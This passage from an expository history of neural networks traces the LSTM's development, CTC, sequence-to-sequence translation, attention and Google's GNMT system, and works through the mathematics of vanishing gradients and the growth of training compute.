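The networks were tiny, with between 93 and 10,504 weights. Training on the longest adding problem took 853,000 sequences, each with 1,000 items or slightly more. If each of the 93 weights required about five operations per item, training took around 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a bit more than twice the total for Le Cun and colleagues' follow-up digit network. A workstation running at 10 million FLOP/s would have finished in half a day. The 1997 experiments therefore didn't strain the hardware of the time, but they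 used no speech, handwriting or text. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left real data to future work and named speech processing, music composition and time series prediction as candidates.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledged what their design could not do. It had trouble when the answer depended on whether two widely separated inputs differed, because remembering only one of them doesn't reduce the error, so training has no easier first step to build on. It could not tell whether a signal had come 99 or 100 steps earlier. In their experiments, they also reset the whole network to zero after each sequence, which requires knowing where each sequence ends.

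### The forget gate, peepholes and the full gradient

Speech and text often arrive as a continuous stream with no marked ends. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) showed that on such streams the content of the LSTM's memory cell can grow without limit until the network breaks down. They took benchmark problems that the LSTM solved easily, ran the sequences together without resets, and found that every algorithm they tried failed, including the LSTM. Adding a forget gate to the LSTM fixed the problem.

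Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already noticed a milder form of the problem in 1997. If a cell's inputs are mostly positive or mostly negative, its content drifts away from zero, and the training signal through the cell's output shrinks. To counter this, they started training with the input gate nearly closed. That was enough for short artificial sequences, but it could not reset a cell whose content had already grown large.

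The next change was the peephole connection, which connects the cell directly to its gates. In the original design, the gates received information about the cell's contents only through its output, so when the output gate was shut, the other gates received none. According to Greff and colleagues, Gers and Schmidhuber added peepholes so that the network could learn precise timings, which had been one of the 1997 design's weaknesses. Peepholes turned out to be optional. The equations for Google's 2016 translation system don't include them, so their absence can't explain the delay in the LSTM's large-scale use, at least in translation.

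LSTM's inventors tried training with the full gradient in 1997 but advised against it. They had seen no significant difference from their truncated version, which took less computation. Graves and Schmidhuber went back to the full gradient in 2005, in *Framewise Phoneme Classification with Bidirectional LSTM and Other Neural Network Architectures*. One practical benefit was that programmers could check their code by changing a weight slightly and seeing whether the error changed by the predicted amount. A truncated gradient is deliberately inexact, so a mismatch could come from either a bug or the approximation. Being able to run this check probably mattered a good deal, because most people in the field wrote their own software.

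In 2005, Graves and Schmidhuber also worked on real speech, training networks to label each short slice of a recording, called a frame, with the speech sound it belonged to. The recordings came from TIMIT, a standard collection of read sentences. The LSTM trained much faster than ordinary recurrent networks and was more accurate. Networks that read the recording both forwards and backwards did better still, since the sounds after a frame help to identify it.

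### Learning from unsegmented speech and handwriting

Labelling frames is a somewhat artificial exercise. A person who dictates a message wants the words, and the training data is usually a recording and its transcript, with nothing to show which moment of sound belongs to which letter. In *Connectionist temporal classification*, Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) wrote that recurrent networks had found so few uses because someone had to cut up the training data beforehand, and a separate program had to turn the network's outputs into a sequence of labels afterwards.

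Their solution, usually shortened to CTC, calculates the error differently. At each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra "blank" label. A path is one choice of label per frame. CTC turns a path into a transcript by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. It adds up the probabilities of all the paths that give the same transcript.

Suppose there are two frames and only one letter, A, and in each frame the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. The paths A-A, A-blank and blank-A all reduce to the transcript "A". Their probabilities are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, so the transcript has a probability of 0.84. Training adjusts the weights to raise this total for the correct transcript, so nobody has to label which frame contains the A. Backpropagation works as usual because the total changes smoothly with the network's outputs.

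According to Schmidhuber, LSTMs trained with CTC won three handwriting contests in 2009. That was twelve years after the LSTM journal paper but only three after CTC, which fits the idea that LSTMs had lacked a suitable training method. But computers also became faster over those years, so the timing doesn't prove it.

A shortage of data is less likely to explain the delay in handwriting and small speech tasks. Greff and colleagues later tested LSTMs on two public collections, one of speech and one of handwriting. Their training set from TIMIT, the speech collection, has 3,696 sequences averaging 304 frames, at 100 frames per second, or about three hours of speech. The handwriting collection has roughly 12,000 lines. People had assembled data on this scale without the web.

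The next step in speech recognition was to stack several LSTM layers. *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) presented what its authors believed to be the first deep LSTM for speech, which did much better than a single layer. The network learned to turn sound directly into a sequence of speech sounds, without a prepared alignment between them. CNNs with many layers had been winning contests since 2011, so LSTMs adopted depth later than CNNs did.

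Google took up the LSTM for speech at about this time. In 2014 Haşim Sak and colleagues at Google added a layer that shrinks the LSTM's output before passing it on, which saves weights when the network has many cells. If Schmidhuber is right that LSTMs reached speech recognition on Android phones in 2015, their first mass-market use came about a year later. His date is plausible given how active Google's speech researchers were.

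### One network reads the sentence and another writes the translation

CTC can't translate, because it assumes that the outputs come in the same order as the inputs. Letters follow the order of sounds, but a German verb may come at the end of a sentence and its English counterpart near the beginning. The number of words can also change. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), the AlexNet co-author Ilya Sutskever and his Google colleagues Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le proposed a simple solution, using one LSTM to read the English sentence word by word and a second LSTM to write the French one.

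When the first LSTM, the encoder, reaches the end of the sentence, its memory holds a long list of numbers that stands for the whole sentence. The second LSTM, the decoder, starts from that list. It gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the program picks a word and feeds it back in as the next input. This continues until the decoder produces a special end marker. If *v* is the list of numbers, the probability of a French sentence *y*₁ … *y*ₙ is the product of its word probabilities:

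*p*(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | English sentence) = *p*(*y*₁ | *v*) · *p*(*y*₂ | *v*, *y*₁) · … · *p*(*y*ₙ | *v*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

Each LSTM had four layers of 1,000 cells, and the list *v* contained 8,000 numbers. The network had 384 million weights, more than six times as many as AlexNet. Only 64 million were in the recurrent connections, and most of the rest were for the vocabulary of 160,000 English and 80,000 French words. The network replaced any other word with an "unknown" marker.

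The team trained the network on 12 million pairs of sentences, containing 304 million English words and 348 million French ones. On a single GPU their program processed about 1,700 words per second, which was too slow for them. They spread the network over eight GPUs, one for each layer and four to calculate the word probabilities, and reached 6,300 words per second. Seven and a half passes through the data took about ten days and would have taken over a month at the single-GPU speed.

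Researchers usually measure translation quality with a score called BLEU, which compares a machine's output with a human translation of the same text. It counts how many of the machine's words also occur in the human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. Repeating a correct word earns no extra credit. If the human wrote "the keys are on the hall table" and the machine "the keys lie on the hall table", then 6 of 7 words match, 4 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 runs of four. BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives about 0.49, or 49 on a scale of 0 to 100. It also penalises output that is too short. As the example shows, a good translation can score far below 100. Researchers calculate the score over a whole test set because a single sentence can easily score zero.

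On the English-to-French test, the baseline system scored 33.30. It used phrase-based translation, the dominant method of the time, which translates and recombines short sequences of words. A single LSTM system scored 30.59, but an average of five, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples, scored 34.81. Sutskever and colleagues reported that this was the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based one on a large task, though the best competing system that year had reached 37.0. When they used the LSTMs to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from the baseline system, the score rose to 36.5.

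One of the most valuable tricks was to feed the English sentence to the network backwards, which needed no better hardware and could have been done in 1997. It raised a single network's score from 26.17 to 30.59, a larger gain than the gap between the neural system and the baseline. Sutskever and colleagues thought it helped because it put the first English words close to the first French words, which made it easier for training to get started.

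The rest of the training method was simple. The weights started as small random numbers, and the optimiser was ordinary gradient descent without momentum, a common refinement. The team shrank any gradient that grew too large, because the LSTM protects against vanishing gradients but not exploding ones. They found the networks "fairly easy to train", which is evidence against the view that translation had been held back by poor optimisers or poor initial weights.

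### Attention

An encoder that stores each sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers has to fit fifty words into the same space as five. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio addressed this problem by giving the decoder access to the encoder's output for every word of the original sentence, a mechanism called attention.

Before the decoder writes each word, a small network scores the encoder's output at each position by comparing it with the decoder's current state. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If three words get scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder then receives the weighted average of the three outputs, which consists mostly of the first. The network computes new scores for the next word, so the average changes too.

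Jagtap and Dhage (2020), in *An In-depth Walkthrough on Evolution of Neural Machine Translation*, give the scores from Bahdanau and colleagues' comparison. On sentences without unknown words, a network with attention scored 34.16 and a similar one without attention scored 26.71. These figures aren't comparable with the five LSTMs' 34.81, because that test included sentences with unknown words. On the whole test set, the network with attention scored only 28.45. It used a simplified relative of the LSTM and was much smaller than the network at Google.

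The gain of more than seven points from attention is still the best evidence that the architecture was unfinished. Attention changes which units connect to which, so training the older design could not have produced it. It was not strictly necessary, though, since Sutskever and colleagues beat the baseline without it in the same year, compensating with a far larger network.

### Google's production system

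Two years later Google replaced phrase-based translation in its main service. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described the new system, GNMT, in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They wrote that neural translation had lagged because it was slow to train and use, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left part of the sentence untranslated. Most of the work on GNMT went into these problems.

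The network has eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers, each with 1,024 units, and attention between them. In the team's experience, plain stacked LSTM layers worked well up to four, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. The memory cell carries the training signal back through time, but not down through the layers. The team solved this with residual connections, which image-recognition researchers had made popular the year before. If a layer receives *x* and produces *m*, the next layer gets *m* + *x* instead of *m*, so there is always a direct path past each layer. The 1997 memory cell similarly adds new content to the old instead of replacing it.

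GNMT splits rare words into pieces, so "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud", while common words stay whole. A vocabulary of 32,000 pieces can form almost any word. Google had first used the method in speech recognition, to solve a problem with Japanese and Korean. On the English-to-French test, the system with word pieces scored 38.95, against 37.90 for one with a vocabulary of whole words. A version that worked letter by letter scored 38.01 but took five times as long per sentence.

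To reduce missing words, the team changed how the program chooses among possible translations. The program had favoured short ones because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The team corrected for length and penalized translations that left source words without attention. With well-chosen settings, these changes raised the score on a development set from 30.3 to 31.4.

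Two kinds of parallelism sped up training. Each copy of the network ran on eight GPUs, with roughly one layer on each, and about a dozen copies trained at the same time on different sentences while updating one shared set of weights. On the public English-to-French data, with 36 million sentence pairs, a basic model took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs. That is 576 GPU-days, compared with 80 for one of the 2014 networks and about 11 for AlexNet. The GPUs differ, so these figures are only a rough guide to the amount of computation.

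The hardware also shaped the architecture. Reading the sentence in both directions helps at every layer, but a bidirectional layer has to finish before the next one can start, which would have left most of the GPUs idle. So only the bottom encoder layer reads in both directions. Attention likewise uses the bottom decoder layer, because using the top one would have prevented the decoder's layers from running in parallel.

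Training happens once, but a translation service has to run the network for every request. A machine with two ordinary processors translated 6,003 test sentences in 1,322 seconds. Adding a GPU raised the time to 3,028 seconds, partly because the search for the best translation kept moving data between the processors and the GPU. Google's own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), took 384 seconds.

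The TPU is fast because it works with small whole numbers, so the team had to convert the network to use them. They divided each row of weights by its largest absolute value, multiplied by 127 and rounded. If the largest weight in a row is 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes 51, and converting it back gives 0.201. During training they also kept the network's running totals within a narrow range so that rounding errors would not build up from word to word. The converted network had a BLEU score of 31.21, against 31.20 for the original.

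Wu and colleagues' headline result was a 60% reduction in translation errors compared with the phrase-based system. They based this figure on quality ratings rather than a count of errors. People fluent in both languages rated translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and the "reduction" is the share of the gap in average ratings between the old system and human translators that GNMT closed. The evaluation covered 500 sentences per language pair, from Wikipedia and news sites. The table gives the average ratings to two decimals, but the shares come from the unrounded figures.

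| Language pair | Share of gap closed | Phrase-based | GNMT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 87% | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| French to English | 83% | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| English to French | 64% | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| Spanish to English | 63% | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 |
| Chinese to English | 60% | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |
| English to Chinese | 58% | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |

The human translators scored only around 5, so the raters were strict or inconsistent. The team had so far tested only short, isolated sentences, not longer passages. But GNMT beat the old system in all six translation directions, which was presumably enough for Google to switch.

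The human ratings were also a useful check on BLEU. The team tried a further round of training that rewarded the network for a score similar to BLEU. On the English-to-French data, this raised the BLEU of an ensemble of eight networks from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this step out of the production experiments.

In 2017, another team at Google introduced the transformer, which keeps attention but drops the recurrent layers, and it soon surpassed GNMT's design.

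### The data Google already had

For image recognition, someone had to build a dataset of photographs, but neural translation could learn from the same material as the older phrase-based systems, which also needed large numbers of sentences paired with human translations. Google launched its own statistical translator in 2006. The exact number of pairs it had then is uncertain, and was surely smaller than in 2016. But the 2014 network needed only 12 million pairs to compete with a phrase-based system, and Google, whose business was collecting the web's text, could very likely have gathered that many pairs years earlier.

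By 2016 Google had far more training data. Wu and colleagues put its production collections at 100 to 1,000 times the size of the public ones for the same languages. The smaller public set, English to German, has 5 million sentence pairs, and 100 times that is 500 million. Overfitting, a serious problem for AlexNet, was no longer a concern. The team used dropout on the public data but found they didn't need it on Google's own.

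So much data was at first a disadvantage for neural networks. Wu and colleagues write that neural systems used to be less accurate than phrase-based ones, especially on very large collections. The 2014 network needed about a day and a third for one pass through 12 million pairs on eight GPUs. A hundred times the public English-to-French data is 3.6 billion pairs, and one pass through that would have taken around 400 days at the same speed. Phrase-based systems could use all of that text and the LSTM could not, so collecting more data helped the older method more.

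This makes a shortage of computing power seem a much better explanation than a shortage of data for the LSTM's wait in translation. The cost of running the service also supports this explanation. Without the TPU, translating a sentence took about a fifth of a second on a whole server, so Google could have trained a good network and still been unable to offer it to the public cheaply.

Computing power doesn't explain everything either. GNMT also used attention, residual connections and word pieces, which were not all available until 2015. The idea of translating end to end with a single network was older. Wu and colleagues cite a 1991 attempt by Lonnie Chrisman, six years before the LSTM's journal paper, that had limited success. A researcher repeating it with an LSTM in 2000 would have had the forget gate but no good way to handle rare words or long sentences.

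The missing pieces also depended on the hardware. Wu and colleagues point out that slow training slows innovation because each experiment takes so long. If a network needs ten days on eight GPUs, a team with enough machines can try a few dozen variations in a year. On hardware a hundred times slower, one run would take almost three years, and nobody would find out that reading the sentence backwards adds four points. Slow computers may therefore explain part of why the LSTM's architecture looks unfinished in those years. The speed at which the pieces arrived after 2013 also suggests this, since attention came within months of the first competitive LSTM translator and the finished service only two years later.

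## Theory: why deep and recurrent networks were hard to train

In 1997 ordinary recurrent networks could not learn to remember a single symbol for ten steps, but by 2014 recurrent networks could translate whole sentences. Part of the reason for the earlier failure is mathematical and applies on any computer, and researchers had worked out most of it by 1994.

### One factor per layer

The simplest deep network is a chain with one unit in each layer. Unit *k* multiplies the output of the unit before it by a weight, adds a bias and applies its activation *h*:

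*y*ₖ = *h*(*w*ₖ · *y*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ)

If *y*ₖ₋₁ changes slightly, the sum in brackets changes *w*ₖ times as much. The output changes by that amount times *h*′ₖ, the slope of the activation at that point. Each layer therefore contributes one factor, and a small change at the start of a chain of *n* layers reaches the end multiplied by

*h*′₁*w*₁ · *h*′₂*w*₂ · … · *h*′ₙ*w*ₙ

Backpropagation multiplies the error by the same factors on its way back, so their product also gives the strength of the training signal at the start of the chain.

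Many early networks used the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve like tanh but with outputs between 0 and 1. Its slope at output *y* is *y*(1 − *y*), which is at most 0.25. With weights of 1, eight sigmoid layers leave at most 0.25⁸ of the signal, or about 0.000015. In a recurrent network, where every time step counts as a layer, 100 steps at a factor of 0.9 leave about 0.000027 of the signal.

Larger weights usually make the problem worse, because they push the sum towards the flat ends of the S, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. For a unit with an input of 1 and no bias, the factor is 0.20 at a weight of 1, 0.07 at a weight of 4 and 0.0005 at a weight of 10. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it also enlarges the signals from recent steps, which still outweigh those from distant steps.

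Hochreiter analysed this problem for recurrent networks in his 1991 Munich diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, supervised by Schmidhuber. He observed that an input from long ago normally has very little influence on the present state of a randomly chosen network, so in practice backpropagation fails to detect that the input mattered. The thesis was in German, which probably limited its readership.

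In a real network each layer has many units, and the signal travels back along every path between them. More units mean more paths, but contributions from paths with opposite signs cancel. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) showed that, in essence, the long-range signal must vanish if the recurrent weights multiply the size of every signal by less than 4 in one step for sigmoid units, or by less than 1 for tanh units, whose slope can reach 1.

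This limits the benefit of faster hardware. Suppose training time is inversely proportional to the size of the signal. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.25, a computer 1,000 times faster extends the network's memory by only about five steps. With a factor of 0.9, the gain is about 66 steps.

Early CNNs suffered much less from vanishing gradients. The 1989 digit reader had only four layers of weights and used tanh units. When a unit's weighted inputs sum to 0.6, the slope of tanh is 0.71, and four such factors still leave a quarter of the gradient. Vanishing gradients didn't stop the network from learning digits, but they did make much deeper networks harder to build.

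### Why a stable memory is hard to train

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, found a deeper reason why recurrent networks were hard to train. They studied a single tanh unit connected to itself. The first three inputs indicate which of two classes a sequence belongs to, every later input is random noise, and at the end the unit must output 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. They made the task as easy as possible by letting the training program adjust those first three inputs directly.

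If the unit's connection to itself has a weight above 1, the unit has two resting values, one positive and one negative. Without strong input it drifts to the one with the same sign as its current value, so its sign can store one bit. At a weight of 1.25, which Bengio and colleagues used as a starting value, the resting values are about 0.71 and −0.71. The slope of tanh there is about 0.50, so each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.62.

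The factor of 0.62 makes the memory reliable. If noise knocks the unit slightly off its resting value, only 62% of the disturbance remains after one step, and it soon almost disappears. But the training signal, which measures how much a small early change affects the final output, shrinks in the same way. After 20 steps, about 0.00007 of it remains. When the unit's value is near zero, the factor is 1.25, so the training signal survives, but noise also grows and can flip the value's sign.

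Bengio and colleagues proved that if a recurrent network of any size stores information by settling into a resting state, either it is sensitive to noise or its gradient vanishes exponentially. In their experiments, training rarely worked when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small, and it became extremely difficult for long sequences.

### The LSTM cell as a remedy

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worked out what would make the factor exactly 1. For a unit connected to itself, *h*′ · *w* must equal 1 whatever the sum is, so the activation must be a straight line. They chose *h*(*x*) = *x* and a weight of 1, which gives the LSTM's memory cell. This unit can keep its value without settling into a resting state, so the 1994 result doesn't apply to it.

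The drawback is that noise entering the unit also stays there. An ordinary input weight can't prevent this, because the same weight has to let the important input in and keep later ones out, so training pushes it in opposite directions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this an input weight conflict. The input gate resolves this conflict because its value can change from step to step. They added the output gate to resolve a similar conflict in the unit's output weights.

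With the forget gate of 2000, the cell's content *s* at time *t* is

*s*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) · *s*(*t* − 1) + *i*(*t*) · *g*(*t*)

where *f* is the value of the forget gate, *i* that of the input gate and *g* the candidate input. If *s*(*t* − 1) changes slightly, *s*(*t*) changes *f*(*t*) times as much. Neither a weight nor the slope of an activation appears in this factor. The signal that travels back along the cell for 100 steps is therefore multiplied by 100 gate values and nothing else. If they are all 0.99, about 0.37 of the signal remains. The 1997 version had no forget gate, which is the same as fixing *f* at 1, so the whole signal remains.

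A forget gate can also make gradients vanish again. With small starting weights and no bias, the gate begins near 0.5, which over 100 time steps shrinks the gradient through the cell state by a factor of 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Programmers can avoid this with a positive starting bias. A bias of 4.6, for example, opens the gate to 0.99.

In the equations that Greff and colleagues give for the modern LSTM, the signal can also leave the cell through its output and return through the gates and inputs of the next step. Along these paths it can shrink or grow, as in any recurrent network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's proof that the signal stays constant holds only for their truncated gradient, which ignores these paths. The full gradient made no real difference in their tests because the signal outside the cells vanished quickly.

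None of this required better hardware. An LSTM needs about as much computation per weight and time step as an ordinary recurrent network, and at most nine times as many weights for the same number of hidden units. Part of the idea dates to Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, which has a chapter on constant backward flow of the error, with "storage nodes" that can hold information for any length of time. Vanishing gradients over time are therefore a good explanation for the failures of recurrent networks before 1997, but not for most of the later delay before LSTMs were used at large scale. The problem remained between stacked layers, and Google's translation team found that plain LSTM layers worked well only up to four layers.

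### Overfitting

Researchers also feared that large networks would overfit. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any five points, reproducing any errors in them, and be badly wrong between them. By the same reasoning, a network with more weights than training examples could memorise the examples.

According to the theory of the time, as LeCun and colleagues summarized it in 1998, the gap between a network's error on new examples and its error on the training set is roughly *k*(*h*/*P*)^α. Here *P* is the number of training examples, *h* is the network's effective capacity, *k* is a constant and α is between 0.5 and 1. A network with 1,000 times the capacity therefore needs 1,000 times as many examples to keep the same gap. If capacity meant the number of weights, AlexNet, which had 1.2 million training photographs, would have needed about 60 million to match LeNet-5's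 ratio of one weight per image.

But a network's capacity depends on more than its number of weights. Results of this kind allow for every function a network could represent, including the worst ones, while gradient descent starts from small weights and finds only some of them. LeCun and colleagues had evidence of this in their tests on handwritten digits. An ordinary network with 300 hidden units got 4.7% of the test digits wrong, and one with 1,000 got 4.5% wrong. The larger network had about 795,000 weights, or 13 for each training image, and by the usual reasoning it should have done much worse. They called this something of a mystery and guessed that gradient descent itself limits how complicated the learned function becomes.

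*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes the belief that complex models must overfit as a misapplication of statistical learning theory that kept the field using models with few weights. Experiments support this view. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard image networks could memorise random labels for the CIFAR-10 images, yet the same kinds of network did well on new images when the labels were real, so the number of weights alone can't determine whether a network overfits.

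The worry about overfitting had some basis, since AlexNet overfitted badly until its builders added dropout and altered copies of the training images. But someone in 2005 who mistakenly thought overfitting was unavoidable would not have tried a network with 50 weights per image, and so would have had little reason to look for ways to make one work.

### Six remedies

The table lists six remedies for these problems, roughly when each came into wide use, and an earlier form of the idea where there is a clear one. The dates for early pre-training, ReLU and the forerunner of dropout come from Schmidhuber, who has a stake in several disputes over credit.

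| Remedy | Wide use | Earlier form | What it does | What a fair test needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layerwise pre-training | 2006 | 1991, for recurrent networks | Trains each layer separately before training the whole | A small network |
| Better initialisation | 2010 | 1998, in digit networks | Keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer | A network with several layers |
| ReLU | 2010–2012 | 1969 | Gives active units a slope of exactly 1 | A small network |
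| Gradient clipping | 2012 | | Shrinks updates that are too large | A small recurrent network |
| Dropout | 2012 | 1990 | Switches off random units to reduce overfitting | A network large enough to overfit |
| Residual connections | 2015 | 1997, in the LSTM's memory cell | Adds a layer's input to its output | A network with dozens of layers |

Layerwise pre-training avoids the long product by training each layer on its own task, so the signal never has to cross many layers. Schmidhuber's 1991 version used a stack of recurrent networks. Each one tried to predict its next input and passed up only the inputs it had failed to predict, so the network above received a shorter sequence. Schmidhuber writes that by 1993 this had solved tasks more than 1,000 steps deep. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later found that it learned their task with a 100-step delay in only a third of trials, and that it failed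 entirely when random symbols left nothing to predict. The computers of the time were good enough to show both the method's strength and its weakness.

Better initialisation means choosing the size of the random starting weights more carefully. In a layer with *n* inputs per unit, the backward signal changes by a factor of about √*n* times the typical size of a weight, if the activation's slope is near 1 and the layers are equally wide. With 500 inputs and weights of about 0.01, the factor is 0.22, and 0.000006 of the signal is left after eight layers. With weights of about 0.045, the factor is 1. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule of this kind in 2010. It can be derived by hand, and LeCun and colleagues were already scaling starting weights to the number of inputs in 1998. Similar reasoning supports the advice in *Machine Learning* (2025) to keep the inputs of every layer centred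 on zero and similar in spread.

An active ReLU has a slope of 1, so eight of them in a row multiply the gradient by 1, while the slopes of eight sigmoids multiply it by at most 0.000015. Along a path of active ReLUs, only the weights can still shrink the gradient. ReLUs with a negative input pass no gradient back, so the starting weights have to be somewhat larger to compensate. The AlexNet team measured ReLU's advantage on a four-layer network, and a laboratory in the 1990s could have run a smaller version of that comparison.

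Gradient clipping deals with exploding gradients, which occur when the factors are larger than 1. Suppose a unit starts at 0.5 and multiplies its value by a weight *w* at each of 50 steps. The slope of the final value with respect to *w* is 25 · *w*⁴⁹, which is 0.14 at *w* = 0.9 and about 2,670 at *w* = 1.1. Where the slope is this steep, one update can move the weight far from any useful value. Clipping limits the length of the gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (30, 40), its length is 50, and a limit of 5 shortens it to (3, 4) without changing its direction.

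Pascanu and colleagues had a reason to expect gradient clipping to work, crude as it is. They argued that the steep wall in the error surface has a wide, smooth region beside it, so a short step away from the wall lands where ordinary gradient descent can continue. An older approach, penalising large weights, also prevents exploding gradients, but it keeps the factors so small that anything the network stores dies out. *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016) credits Mikolov with the first version of clipping and notes that it improved both training and test error on a standard collection of English text. This suggests that clipping helps training itself rather than reducing overfitting.

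Vanishing gradients have no equally simple fix. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out that an exploding gradient is easy to detect by measuring its length. A gradient near zero could mean either that the early input doesn't matter or that the network's weights fail to capture its influence.

Dropout usually switches off each unit with a probability of one half, making a new random choice for every training example. Because a unit can't rely on any particular other unit being present, it has to be useful in many combinations. At test time all units are active and their outputs are halved, which roughly averages the predictions of all the smaller networks sampled during training. The idea is simple, but a researcher in 1990 would have had trouble seeing the benefit, because overfitting was a smaller problem in a network of a few thousand weights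 and dropout would have roughly doubled the training time.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which raises the layer's factor by 1. If a layer's output changes by 0.1 when its input changes by 1, its factor is 0.1, and eight such layers leave 10⁻⁸ of the signal. With residual connections, the factor is 1.1, and the eight layers pass on about twice the original signal. Schmidhuber traces the idea to the LSTM. In May 2015, his students built the Highway Network, which used LSTM-style gates between the layers of a network without recurrence. It worked with hundreds of layers, when earlier networks had at most a few tens. Microsoft's ResNet, which won that year's ImageNet contest, drops the gates and always adds the input.

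Residual connections are based on the equation of the LSTM's memory cell, which was already 18 years old in 2015. Writing the equation down did not require faster hardware, but it is of little use in a four-layer network, and few people trained networks of twenty or more layers before about 2014. The need for residual connections became obvious only after faster hardware had made such deep networks practical to train.

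### Whether researchers could have found them sooner

So none of the six remedies needed new hardware to formulate, and most needed little hardware to test. Leech and colleagues report a calculation by Arora and Zhang that further supports calling the remedies easy. Taking the best practice of 2011 as given, Arora and Zhang found that a network with 95% accuracy on ImageNet could be completely described in 1,032 bits, about as much as 129 characters of plain text. The essential additions to 2011 practice were residual connections and batch normalisation, a 2015 method that rescales the values inside a network using the averages of a small group of training examples.

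Later work also showed that very deep networks don't need residual connections to train. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group trained deep networks without convolution by plain backpropagation on GPUs, without pre-training, and set a new record on the MNIST digits. He recalls an earlier claim that "nobody in their right mind would ever suggest" doing this. In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues at Google trained plain tanh CNNs with 10,000 layers, without residual connections or batch normalisation. They chose starting weights that preserve the length of a signal as it passes through a layer, and set the scale so that the tanh units didn't squash it.

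This suggests that older network designs could have been trained at much greater depth with better random initial weights. It doesn't show that this would have helped much in 1995, because being able to train a deeper network doesn't guarantee better accuracy, and a 10,000-layer network was far beyond the computers of the time.

The short description can also make the recipe seem easier to find than it was. Arora and Zhang could write it in 129 characters because they already knew what worked. There are 2¹⁰³² strings of that length, and the only way to find out whether a recipe worked was to train a network with it. Some remedies also show little benefit alone. Dropout is of little use in a small network, and ReLUs can fail in a deep network whose starting weights are too small.

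After 1994, the right direction was unclear. Bengio and colleagues had shown that gradient descent struggles with long delays, so they looked for alternatives to ordinary gradient descent, including simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Three years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber kept gradient descent and changed the network's units instead. Both approaches were sensible responses to the same mathematics, and it took experiments to tell which was better.

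Experiments were slow. Hochreiter ran his on Sun workstations in 1991, some for as long as a week, though other programs had priority on the same machines. He wrote that limited computing time had kept him from comparing the learning algorithms as widely as he wanted.

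## Computing power: what the hardware of each period could have trained

Hochreiter was short of computer time in 1991, even though his networks were tiny. AlexNet and GNMT were far larger, and one can estimate how long the machines of 1989 or 1997 would have taken to train them. The estimate depends on whether one counts every machine that existed or only those a researcher could afford and program.

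### How training compute grew

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected training-compute estimates for 123 milestone machine-learning systems. Training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every 6 months after that. Over ten years, the earlier rate multiplies compute by about 64, and the later rate by about a million.

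The early doubling time is less certain and could be anywhere from 17 to 29 months, because only 19 of the systems date from before 2010. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives a doubling time of about two years up to 2012 and 3.4 months after that. Sevilla and colleagues think the 3.4-month figure comes from a small sample that mixed ordinary systems with a few far larger ones, which companies began to train in late 2015.

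A doubling time of 20 months is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Before 2010, then, training runs grew about as fast as chips improved. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, add that computing power per dollar grew about as fast as computing power per chip, so a typical training run cost about the same for decades. OpenAI found that booms and winters in AI had only a small effect on the compute used, but it had only a handful of systems from before 2012, so it could easily have missed a dip of a few years.

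According to OpenAI, the computing power used for training grew after 2012 mostly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Better chips were no longer the main source of growth.

### The hardware lottery

Operation counts ignore the fact that some kinds of chip suit neural networks much better than others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea in computer science often succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of the day, and that a better idea can fail because it doesn't. Her main example of such a failure is deep neural networks, which lost out for decades.

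Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying and adding. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another, so a machine with enough circuits could do them all at once. Ordinary processors (CPUs) work through a program more or less one instruction at a time, and data reaches them from memory through a single channel. When a network's weights don't fit in the small, fast memory on the chip, the processor spends much of its time waiting for them.

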